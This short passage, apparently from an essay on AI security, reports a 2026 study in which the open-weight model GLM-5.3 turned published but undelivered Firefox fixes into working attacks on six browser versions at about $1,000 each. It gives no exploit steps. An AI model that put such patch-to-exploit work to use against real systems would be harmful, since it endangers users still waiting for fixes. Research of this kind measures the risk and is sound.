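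Preparation also fails if repairs don't reach people in time. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the underlying weaknesses and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert points out that an attacker must still get people to visit a malicious website. But software makers have long relied on attackers needing time to study a fix, and open-weight models are making that time much shorter.
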